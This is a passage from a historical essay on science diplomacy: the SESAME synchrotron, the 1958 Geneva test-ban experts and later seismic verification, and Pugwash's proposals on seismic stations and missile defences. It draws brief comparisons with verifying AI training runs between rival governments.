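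Israel, Jordan and Turkey paid their $5 million, but Iran has not. According to Rabinovici, Iran acknowledges the commitment but says that sanctions prevent it from paying. Under the statutes, a member loses its vote if it owes more than a year's regular contributions, and its membership after four years without payment, but the Council can waive either penalty if the cause is beyond the member's control. The waiver lets the other members keep a sanctioned country in the organisation without taking a position on the sanctions.

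SESAME has always been short of money. Its 2022 budget was about $5.3 million, which Rabinovici calls much smaller than that of any modern light source. It operated five beamlines in 2025, although the ring has room for more than 20. Serdar Altın, a Turkish physicist who uses the laboratory, said in Horizons' *Can research bring peace to the Middle East* (2024) that the main problem for science in the region was funding, not political tension.

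### Assassinations and wars

In 2010 assassins in Tehran killed two Iranian physicists, Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, who had both taken part in SESAME. Middle East Eye links both men to the project, but Daily Sabah's *Joint Middle East physics center to launch in fall* (2017) links only one. Iran blamed Israel for the killings but stayed in the project, and two years later it made its pledge alongside Israel's.

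At the laboratory's opening ceremony in 2017, Rabinovici was amazed that delegates from hostile states listened to each other's speeches without walking out. But Israel's science minister, Ofir Akunis, had refused to come because he objected to Jordan's response after a Jordanian citizen stabbed an Israeli policeman in East Jerusalem and was killed.

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, a week after SESAME closed a call for proposals that drew applications from both Israel and Iran. Semën Gorfman, a materials scientist at Tel Aviv University, cancelled his fourth visit, which he had planned for 8 October. The following year he told the magazine Horizons that he doubted he could persuade his students to go and that he would hesitate himself. Horizons also approached nine scientists from Palestine, Iran and Egypt. None would speak publicly, and some were uncomfortable "talking about peace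 when bombs are falling".

Israel and Iran then fought each other directly. Physics World reported that attacks during their 12-day war in June 2025 hit Israel's Weizmann Institute and Ben Gurion University, and that attacks on Iran in 2026 damaged several universities, including Sharif University of Technology. The 2026 war began on 28 February with an American and Israeli assault on Iran, according to Arab News' *Saudi FM in four-way ministerial meeting*.

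Iran and Israel were both still members of SESAME in 2026. The European light source ESRF (2026), which hosted the SESAME Council in Grenoble on 19 and 20 May, listed them among the current members. The European Commission's *The role of research & technology infrastructures in science diplomacy*, which announced a symposium at SESAME on 28 October, did the same. It is unclear whether their officials still attended meetings together, since ESRF did not name the delegations in Grenoble, or whether their scientists still used the machine, since Toukan's count of proposals by country ends in early 2024.

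Other members' commitment also varies. Bahrain, a founding member, has left, and Lausi and colleagues noted in 2025 that Pakistan was inclined to leave, though it was still listed as a member in 2026. Germany signed an agreement to become an associate member in September 2026, according to Khaberni's *ألمانيا عضو منتسب في المركز الدولي لضوء السنكروترون (سيسامي)* (2026). The Council approved Iraq for the same status in 2023, but COGERIL's *Germany to become Associate Member of SESAME* describes Germany as the first to obtain it, so Iraq seems not to have completed the process.

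### Contact, science and peace

SESAME's supporters make three claims that need different evidence: that people from hostile countries stayed in contact, that the laboratory produced good science, and that it improved relations between their governments.

Formal contact certainly survived events much worse than the bombings that ended the Dahab meetings, probably because of how SESAME is set up. A conference needs everyone to agree to come again each time, while a SESAME member stays in unless it gives notice, and leaving would mean giving up its vote and its stake in the machine. Most AI meetings between rivals are like Dahab in this respect, because a government that is angry about chip controls or Taiwan can decline the next invitation.

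Personal contact is harder to measure, and there may never have been much between Israelis and Iranians. Of the 729 proposals that Toukan had counted by March 2024, Iran's scientists submitted 90 and Israel's 19, the fewest of any member. Palestinians submitted 23. DW's *Rocky science and diplomacy in the Middle East* observed that Palestinians cannot easily use the laboratory, although it is only a short drive away. Gorfman shared a guest house with an Iranian researcher and enjoyed working with an Egyptian member of staff, but most of SESAME's staff took the bus back to Amman at four in the afternoon. He also pointed out that he had worked with Iranians for years at similar facilities in France, Germany and Italy.

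By March 2025, SESAME's users had published 133 papers, and the laboratory had received 1,038 proposals from 45 countries. The research includes work on battery materials, the progression of an aggressive breast cancer, and soil pollution beside a Jordanian steel factory. A Turkish scientist who struggles to get time at a French synchrotron can do experiments at SESAME that strengthen his papers. The laboratory's output is respectable for one with so little money, although in 2023 Rabinovici was still hoping for a significant discovery that people would associate with it.

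The benefit to scientists also helps to explain why governments stay. SESAME has the only machine of its kind in the region, and if a country left, its researchers would have to travel further and compete harder to use one elsewhere. The host of an AI meeting has nothing comparable to offer the United States and China, whose companies already own the most powerful models. It could offer information about a rival's safety methods, but participants would not need to return once they had it.

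There is little evidence for the claim about governments. How much this matters depends on what the founders promised. Slides from a lecture at CERN list "improved understanding among peoples of diverse backgrounds" as one of SESAME's objectives, which does not require any change in foreign policy. Rabinovici told Scientific American that he wanted to work with Israel's neighbours and "do something for our common humanity". Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific beacon in the Middle East* (2017) described a larger hope behind the project, the belief that scientific collaboration would provide small steps toward better relations between mutually distrustful countries.

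Some relations improved inside the laboratory. Schopper thought it a "miracle" that officials from Israel and Iran, and from Turkey and Cyprus, worked together so well. The journalist Sam Viney reported that Chris Llewellyn Smith, Schopper's successor, called the Council the only body outside the United Nations where Israel and Iran were represented in the same room. The governments went beyond courtesy in 2012, when they jointly pledged money, but the pledge concerned only SESAME itself. In their accounts, none of the founders credits the laboratory with changing what any government did elsewhere.

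Lausi and colleagues, who include the laboratory's science director and the president of its Council, write that SESAME has brought excellent science to the region. But they say its other objective, getting former enemies to work together for peaceful ends as at CERN, "remains elusive". Gorfman called its contribution to peace "just a drop in the ocean".

It seems unfair to expect a laboratory with a budget of $5 million to prevent a war, and friendships between young scientists might affect politics decades later. But the people who go to SESAME may be those who least need to change their minds. Both Gorfman and Altın said they paid no attention to their colleagues' nationality. To show that the laboratory had changed attitudes, someone would have to compare its users' views before and after their visits, or compare them with the views of scientists who never went.

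SESAME also never tried to settle its members' main military dispute, which is over Iran's nuclear programme. The rule that kept Iranian and Israeli officials meeting also barred them from discussing that subject. Al-Monitor's *US, Israel nukes brought no advantage in Mideast war talks* (2026) reported that the presidents of the United States and Iran signed an agreement in June 2026 to prepare for detailed negotiations on the programme and on sanctions relief. If those negotiations succeed, Iran may at last be able to pay SESAME its $5 million.

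## The Geneva experts of 1958 and the nuclear test ban

In the summer of 1958, eight governments sent experts to Geneva to work out whether anyone could catch a country that broke a ban on nuclear tests. The experts came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. Unlike CERN and SESAME, which kept weapons off the agenda, the meeting covered nuclear weapons, but only as a physics problem. Politicians would decide later whether to have a ban.

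Fear of radioactive fallout had made testing a diplomatic issue. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. By 1957 Washington and Moscow were both willing to discuss a ban, but they disagreed about whether the ban or the monitoring should come first, as Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). The Americans wanted a monitoring system before they signed anything, because they thought a closed society could test in secret. The Soviet government had long wanted the ban first, and suspected that inspectors who came before a ban would be spies.

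In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed technical talks. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused, arguing that a test ban was a political matter. Eisenhower replied that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and Khrushchev accepted in May. The Soviets took Eisenhower's reply to mean that a ban would follow once the experts had settled the details, but the Americans only meant to find out whether a ban was feasible.

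A technical meeting also suited the American government, which was divided over a test ban. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, leaned towards a ban, while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed one. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call technical meetings a neutral device that both camps could accept. The government did not have to decide beforehand what it would do if the experts found that monitoring was possible.

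### A purely scientific brief

Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* quotes Dulles telling reporters that the American experts would treat the question as "a purely scientific technical matter" and would need no political guidance. The State Department sent three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat, as a full member.

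The Americans' one political instruction was that the monitoring system had to cover mainland China, where the Soviet Union might otherwise test in secret. But the United States did not recognise China's government, so the experts could not mention the country and had to ask for a "worldwide" system, according to Jacobson and Stein.

The Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to get the West to agree that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegates refused to discuss anything but detection. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and then gave way. Herbert Scoville, an American intelligence official, described the dispute in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a restricted account that the CIA later released.

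Even on technical matters, neither side told all it knew, because each wanted to hide how well it could detect the other's tests. The head of the Soviet delegation, Yevgeny Fedorov, announced that his country had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that season. The Americans had attempted 32, but two had failed. Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships had been listening to American radio traffic.

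### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The experts agreed fairly easily about tests in the air and the oceans, which produce sound waves and radioactive debris and, in the air, a burst of radio signals. But a bomb exploded deep underground may release no debris, and the only sign that reaches a distant observer is a tremor. Earthquakes produce thousands of similar tremors every year.

The method they chose relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave should push the ground up at every distant station. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. A clear downward first movement at any station would therefore rule out a bomb. To be reasonably sure of detecting such a movement, the Western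 experts wanted at least five stations to get a strong signal from any tremor.

The experts had little evidence. The United States had conducted only one fully contained underground test, Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

The number of stations depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions would require about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 and wanted to rely on existing earthquake stations to detect underground tests. The Western experts objected that a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in its own instruments.

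The British physicist William Penney then proposed a compromise based on five kilotons, which the conference adopted on 21 August. It called for 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. The system would identify at least 90% of earthquakes equivalent to a five-kiloton explosion, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to one kiloton. It would leave 20 to 100 tremors a year at or above the five-kiloton level unexplained, and inspectors would have to visit those sites.

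Raising the detection threshold from one kiloton to five made the network affordable, but it also meant accepting that a country might get away with smaller tests. The experts could use physics to work out what each network would miss, but not to decide how much cheating the United States could tolerate. Dulles had not told his experts that either, so they in effect made a national security decision in talks that were officially technical.

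The Soviet experts made political decisions too. They accepted 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory, each with at least 30 staff. After weeks of resistance, they agreed to allow occasional air-sampling flights over their country, in Soviet planes with foreign observers aboard. They also accepted inspection in principle. Scoville wrote that many American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviets wanted a system they could cheat, and that every Western delegate he asked had changed his mind.

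The conference therefore achieved a good deal by keeping the ban off the agenda. The day after it ended, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations and offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of the talks. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs that November. After that, none of the three nuclear powers is known to have tested until September 1961, although France exploded its first bomb in 1960.

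### New data and a big hole

The agreement on the science did not last. In October 1958 the United States set off several underground explosions in a series called Hardtack II. In January 1959 its negotiators told Tsarapkin that the new data showed the Geneva network would reach 90% identification at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be impossible to distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. The Geneva report had put the number at 20 to 100.

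American scientists also found a way to evade a ban. At the suggestion of Edward Teller, the most prominent opponent of a ban, physicists at the RAND Corporation studied the effect of exploding a bomb in a very large underground cavity. In a tight hole, the blast crushes the surrounding rock and drives a strong wave through it. A big enough cavity lowers the pressure on the walls so much that the rock springs back, and the wave is far weaker. Albert Latter and his colleagues at RAND calculated that a cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton bomb might look like a one-kiloton bomb.

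The Soviets refused for months to discuss the new data. When they sent seismologists to a second technical meeting in Geneva, in November and December 1959, Fedorov treated the 1958 report as a binding agreement. He argued that the American seismograph's readings did not count because it was not the model the report specified. James Fisk, his American counterpart, pointed out that no existing instrument met the specification, including the Soviet ones. Fedorov replied that the Bible was "subject to many interpretations and exegeses" but that their joint report was not.

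The most revealing quarrel was over a formula. Both sides had to estimate the magnitude *M* of the tremor that an explosion of *Y* kilotons would cause. Barth gives the two versions:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas differ by only about a tenth of a unit at 20 kilotons but by more than half a unit at one kiloton. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, the gap at one kiloton led to very different counts. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets concluded that 3,000 were. If the Americans were right, monitors would have to find a small bomb among about eight times as many earthquakes as the Soviets had estimated.

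Part of the difference arose because the two sides trusted different readings. Seismic waves are weak at distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres because of how the Earth's interior bends them. The Soviets left out readings from this "shadow zone" as unreliable, which raised the average magnitude, while the Americans kept them. Both choices could be defended scientifically, and each supported the position of the government whose scientists made it.

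Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. But he found no evidence that the Americans had been instructed to disagree or that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. Hans Bethe, who strongly supported a ban, helped Latter present the cavity theory because he thought it was correct. He later wrote that the Russians "seemed stunned", since presenting it implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The meeting ended with three separate national statements.

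Both sides had been too certain. Romney expected 100 to 500 confusing earthquakes each year in the Soviet Union and China, but Richards and Zavales report that the true number was approximately zero. The cavity theory was sound, but the engineering was very difficult. In 1962 American officials planned a cavity for a 100-ton (0.1-kiloton) explosion for $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started digging.

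The method that everyone had accepted in 1958 also failed, because background vibration often hides the first movement of the ground. In the early 1960s, seismologists found a better one that uses waves along the Earth's surface, which the Geneva experts had hardly considered. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times stronger.

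### Twenty inspections or three

The diplomats meanwhile argued about inspections. The West wanted technical criteria to trigger them automatically. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to vote on each case, with a veto for every nuclear power, and later proposed a fixed annual number chosen on political grounds. In February 1960 the United States also accepted a quota. Its figure was about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, which it described as 30% of the tremors that the network would fail to identify, while the Soviet Union offered three.

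By the end of 1962 the United States had lowered its demand to between eight and ten on-site inspections a year, partly because of better data. Americans had estimated the number of Soviet earthquakes from records for two years, 1932 and 1936. With newer records they cut their estimate of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40. Khrushchev still offered two or three inspections. He was also willing to accept sealed automatic seismic stations, which American and Soviet scientists had suggested privately.

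Seismologists could not determine whether three inspections would be enough to deter cheating if eight were, because the answer depended on how much a government feared exposure and how much it could gain from a secret test. Inspectors could also miss a test by searching the wrong area. When the Americans exploded a three-kiloton device in New Mexico in 1961, seismologists' estimate of its location was so far off that the actual site would have fallen outside the area a Soviet proposal opened to inspectors. They also estimated its depth as 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres, so they would have classified it as an earthquake. Khrushchev's concern was the inspectors' presence, because he believed they would spy.

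The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could watch for most such tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no control posts or inspectors, and it contains no provisions on verification. At the last talks in Moscow, the Americans again sought a complete ban and asked to introduce their seismologist, Frank Press, to his Soviet colleagues. Their hosts said those colleagues were all away or otherwise unavailable.

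Verification was probably not the only obstacle. President Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and wanted the support of his military chiefs, who made it conditional on an extensive programme of underground testing. Jacobson and Stein conclude that Kennedy and Khrushchev would both have gone further than other powerful people in their governments. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

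### The second generation

Seismology benefited greatly from the failure at Geneva. In the early 1960s the Pentagon increased American government funding for the field more than thirtyfold. The money helped pay for a network of about 125 standardized seismic stations around the world, whose records also helped geologists show that the continents move. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had demanded in 1963.

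In 1976 Sweden proposed that the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a new group of experts to study how to monitor a complete test ban (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1976). The group's official name mentioned only "measures to detect and identify seismic events", not bombs. Diplomats usually call it the Group of Scientific Experts. It met for 20 years, with the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal as its scientific secretary throughout, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna.

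The group designed and tested a system for exchanging data. In the first trial, in 1984, countries exchanged mainly basic measurements of each tremor, such as when the waves arrived (Console, *The GSE Story*). A second trial in 1991 added full recordings, and a third began in 1995 as a rehearsal for a permanent network. The experts adopted their 1984 report unanimously, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), at a time when Moscow had broken off nuclear arms talks with Washington.

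In 1986 private scientists brought foreign monitors onto Soviet soil, which Soviet negotiators had resisted since the 1950s. Under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan that July, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, and when it resumed them in 1987 it made the Americans switch off their equipment during each explosion. The project therefore verified very little. Amramina (2021), in *A Common Language of the Earth*, credits the success of American and Soviet work in the earth sciences mainly to the commitment of mid-level scientists.

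In 1988 the two governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American specialists measured a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan and Soviet specialists measured an American one in Nevada. The governments were trying to settle a dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration had claimed that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and much of its evidence depended on converting seismic magnitude into yield.

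The rock under the Soviet site transmits seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. Under the formulas that Richards and Zavales give for the two sites, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.1. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude would give a yield of about 470 kilotons. American agencies allowed for part of this difference but could not be sure how large it was. Specialists at each other's test sites could measure an explosion directly and compare the result with the seismic signal. The two sides agreed on verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December.

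Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994. Their mandate, published by the Acronym Institute, directed the diplomats to take the expert group's work into account. India blocked consensus in Geneva in August 1996, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about the number of land stations that Penney proposed in 1958. It sets no annual quota of inspections. Any member may request one, and it goes ahead if 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's council vote for it.

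Inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by all 44 states it names. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but the United States and China, both among the 44, have only signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring stations already operate, and they recorded all six of North Korea's announced tests, including one of less than a kiloton. Their funding may not be secure, however, according to The Brussels Times's *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

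### Progress or delay?

People who favour technical meetings can point to the 1996 test ban treaty. Its negotiators finished in under three years largely because experts from both blocs had already spent two decades designing and testing the monitoring system. The 1958 conference also helped bring about a nearly three-year pause in testing and win Soviet concessions that diplomats had failed to obtain.

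The opposing view is that Khrushchev was right in 1958 and technical talks let governments stall. Opponents of a ban in Washington could support more research without saying they wanted to go on testing, and each new doubt about detection gave them another reason to wait. The best evidence for this view comes from after 1963. If poor seismology had been the main obstacle, governments should have banned underground tests soon after seismologists solved the problem in the late 1960s, but they waited until the Cold War was over.

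The evidence suggests that technical work determined what kind of treaty was possible but had much less influence on when governments signed it. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the leaders wanted an agreement and settled for a partial ban that required no further work from seismologists. In the 1990s governments wanted a complete ban, and the design was ready. Governments that thought they could tolerate underground testing had accepted the 30-year delay.

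In 1962, the Kennedy administration had encouraging new data but decided against another joint technical meeting. Jacobson and Stein write that officials doubted scientists could stay out of politics in such a political setting. The administration first settled the facts internally, then sent scientists to Geneva to explain them informally to the neutral delegations. The scientists won over many of the neutrals but not the Soviet Union.

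### What would an AI conference measure?

An AI equivalent of the 1958 conference would probably try to measure training runs, the long computations that produce a model, from signs such as a data centre's electricity use. Experts would need a threshold, like the five kilotons in 1958, and an estimate of how many data centres would be wrongly suspected. They would also have to consider that a developer might evade detection by splitting one large run among many small sites, much as a country might muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity.

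Seismologists had an easier task than monitors of AI training would have. An explosion sends waves through the whole planet, so a station in Norway can record a test in Kazakhstan without Kazakhstan's permission. A training run sends no comparable signal abroad. Satellites may be able to see a data centre and its cooling equipment, but they cannot tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Monitors would therefore need access to the site or its records from the start, and Moscow and Washington could not agree on access in the test ban talks.

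Yield was also a fairly good measure of what governments cared about, and a kiloton meant the same in 1996 as in 1958. Computing power is only a rough guide to what an AI model can do. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, a training run below any fixed limit can produce a more dangerous model than negotiators expected when they set it. Experts would have to revise the limit repeatedly, and the dispute over the Hardtack data suggests how a government might react when a rival's scientists ask to reconsider an agreed number.

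The public release of an AI model is as visible as a nuclear test in the atmosphere, because scientists in a rival country can usually examine the model themselves. Governments could therefore agree on limits for released models without admitting inspectors. But companies could keep building more dangerous models for their own use, just as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground after 1963.

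## Pugwash and the move from exchange to arms control proposals

While diplomats in Geneva argued about inspections, scientists from both blocs discussed the same problem in private at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957 and still take place. The Geneva experts of 1958 had to leave the question of a test ban to politicians, but scientists at Pugwash could say what they thought governments should do about nuclear weapons because none of them officially spoke for a government. They discussed two proposals that later reached national leaders, one for unmanned seismic stations to monitor a test ban and the other for limits on missile defences.

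### From fallout to weapons

The Pugwash conferences grew out of alarm about the hydrogen bomb. After the American test of March 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, officials maintained that fallout posed little danger to health. Scientists publicly challenged them (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018). The size of the danger was still unclear, but physicists and biologists had more to contribute to the dispute than generals did.

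On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London that became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. It warned that the hydrogen bomb put the future of the human race in doubt, and it called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully and on scientists to meet in conference. Eleven people had signed it, including nine Nobel laureates. One was Albert Einstein, who had died that April. Russell was firmly anti-communist, but he had worked on the text with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist. Only one signatory, Leopold Infeld of Poland, lived in the Eastern bloc.

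The conference took two years to arrange. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, paid for it and offered his estate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957: Australia, Austria, Britain, Canada, China, France, Japan, Poland, the United States and the Soviet Union, which sent four. They split into three committees, on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons, and the social responsibility of scientists.

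Weapons policy was therefore on the agenda from the start, but the participants' knowledge of radiation gave them their claim to be heard. Joseph Rotblat, who ran the conferences from London until 1973, worked in radiation biology, and his American colleague Eugene Rabinowitch was a biophysicist. They could discuss the effects of fallout as specialists, but they had no special expertise in disarmament. The third conference, held in Austria in September 1958, went further and issued a declaration that covered the hazards of testing as well as how to end the arms race and war itself.

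### Individuals, privacy and no attribution

At the end of the first meeting, the participants set up a Continuing Committee, which chose the topics and decided whom to invite. Scientists came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it. They could repeat outside the room what they had heard, but not who had said it. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how carefully the committee planned the meetings. Participants circulated their papers in advance, then spent three to five days together in a good hotel, with small rooms set aside for private talks and plenty of picnics and concerts. Afterwards the conference published a statement of its findings and recommendations.

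These rules made it possible to discuss what governments should do. When a diplomat mentions a lower number of inspections, the other side treats it as a concession and asks for more. A scientist at Pugwash could suggest the same number, and his government could ignore it. Around 1967, Rotblat described the conferences as a channel through which ideas could be "ventilated before they were taken up officially". But governments could also ignore agreements that their scientists had reached.

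The committee worked hard to look neutral. From 1958 it had three members each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. It was wary of the word "peace", which many in the West associated with Soviet propaganda, and it tried to invite Western scientists from the left and the right. It also broke with Eaton, whose friendship with Khrushchev had become an embarrassment. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), after he gave a press interview about the conferences, the three American committee members published a letter in The Washington Post explaining how Pugwash worked.

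The claim to independence was partly untrue, because the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and China chose their participants for political reliability, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards. The Western organisers knew this. Kraft and Sachse call the idea that scientists could set aside their national loyalties a myth, but one the project needed, because it gave people a reason to come and to keep talking when relations were bad.

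### The sealed seismic stations

By the summer of 1962 the test ban talks were stuck on how many foreign inspectors could enter the Soviet Union. At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London from 3 to 7 September, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement proposing a large network of automatic seismic stations. Newspapers called the stations "black boxes". Each station would record tremors in sealed equipment, and an international authority would check the equipment periodically and analyse the records. The purpose, in the scientists' words quoted in FAS's *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962), was that the authority would "need to request very few on-site inspections".

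The attraction for Moscow was obvious. Unlike the staff of a control post, a machine could not spy on a nearby air base.

Jacobson and Stein connect the proposal with the American Alexander Rich and with two Soviet scientists, Igor Tamm and Yuri Riznichenko. Tamm had been one of the Soviet experts at Geneva in 1958, and Riznichenko had taken part in the second technical meeting there in 1959. Even if the two came to London as individuals, they knew their government's position well.

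Three weeks after the conference, Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, asked Kennedy whether he had noticed the suggestion. Khrushchev called it "a sort of mechanical control without men". He offered to accept stations near the borders of the nuclear powers and two or three on their territory, in areas where earthquakes were frequent. He was encouraged that prominent American scientists had approved. He wrote, "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement", and thought the governments could now move quickly.

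In a private letter, a head of government named the conference and adopted a proposal made there. Historians of unofficial diplomacy rarely find such good evidence. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* shows that Kennedy and his advisers were discussing the letter by the next day.

The origin of the idea is unclear from the letter. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney, the physicist who had proposed the five-kiloton compromise in 1958. Kennedy later replied that his advisers had described it as a Soviet proposal. According to FAS, American negotiators had earlier suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed ones. Each leader had a reason to credit the other's side. Kennedy, for example, would find a Western proposal harder to refuse. Soviet officials may have sent the idea to London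 with their scientists, in which case the conference let Moscow see how Americans would react before making an offer.

Kennedy's first answer, in October, was friendly. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, he agreed that the conference had produced interesting suggestions, but he wanted many more than two or three stations. He thought the stations would still leave doubt about some tremors, so a "modest number" of inspections would remain necessary. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, similarly told the House of Commons that the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified tremors but would not "dispose of the need for verification", according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past.

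After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev named three sites for seismic stations and again accepted two or three inspections a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, objected that the sites lay outside the regions with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help detect tremors but do little to show which were natural. He wanted several stations each near Kamchatka in the far east and Tashkent in Central Asia. He also wanted American or international observers to visit with portable seismometers. These visits would have brought back some of the foreigners the stations were supposed to replace.

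Kennedy then wrote that none of the Americans who signed the statement had represented the government or discussed the matter with responsible officials, and that none was a seismologist. He took their agreement to mean only that the idea deserved further study. The scientists had been able to make the proposal because of the rule that participants represented nobody, but the same rule gave Kennedy a reason to discount it. His complaint about expertise was also fair. Riznichenko was a seismologist, so if he signed, only the Soviet side had the relevant specialist.

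Officials took over the talks in January 1963. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations. At a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet negotiators handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations in their country and offered to share data from them. The American negotiator read out suggestions for automatic stations in the United States. But the United States reportedly wanted seven to ten stations on Soviet soil, including several in western Russia, according to the *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1963).

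Evidence presented to Congress that March helps explain why the boxes could not replace inspectors. About 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 occurred in the Soviet Union each year. Stations outside the country could definitely identify 20 of them as earthquakes and would find some signs of an earthquake in another 75, leaving 75 unidentified. Officials estimated that automatic stations would improve identification by 15% to 60%. If the higher figure applied to the unidentified 75, about 30 would still be in doubt. The United States was by then asking for seven inspections a year.

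The treaty that the two governments signed that summer did not cover underground tests, so it left out the stations too. The Pugwash proposal had gone from a conference to the two leaders in three weeks, and it gave their negotiators something new to discuss for several months. But it did not settle their disagreement, because the United States still wanted inspectors on the ground and the Soviet Union wanted almost none.

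### The argument against missile defences

The other proposal took a decade and depended on the less obvious argument that a weapon can be dangerous even if it can only shoot down incoming missiles. Suppose a country relies on 200 missiles to deter an attack, and its rival builds a defence that can stop half of them. The first country can restore the threat by building 200 more. The rival may then expand its defence, and both will have spent a great deal without becoming safer. In a crisis, a country with a defence might also be tempted to strike first, because it would then have to stop only the missiles that survived its attack.

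Soviet policy did not reflect this argument in 1962. That September the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the United Nations that in the first stage of disarmament the two powers could each keep a limited number of long-range missiles. They could also keep some "anti-missile missiles", the weapons that critics later wanted to restrict. Bernard Feld, an American physicist who later succeeded Rotblat at Pugwash, welcomed the speech in a letter that FAS reprinted. He thought the plan came close to what many Western advocates of arms control favoured, a "minimum deterrent" just large enough to make a nuclear attack suicidal.

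Pugwash claimed in its own newsletter that there was "little doubt" the conferences had inspired Gromyko's proposal, and mentioned a contribution by the British physicist Patrick Blackett at a conference in Cambridge earlier in 1962 (Pugwash, 1964). This is much weaker evidence than Khrushchev's letter. Gromyko's speech followed the conference, but many people were discussing minimum deterrence by then, and Soviet officials could have read about it.

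Two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued against missile defences at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Ruina had recently directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Gell-Mann was the theorist whose military advice later caused trouble at CERN. Soviet participants were sceptical because they thought a government had a duty to protect its people. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still held that view in June 1967, when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed him to limit defences at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey.

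The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller body that grew out of Pugwash, gave the scientists more time to discuss missile defense. Its leading members were Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1968 Moscow agreed to negotiate on offensive and defensive missiles together. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 limited each side to two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

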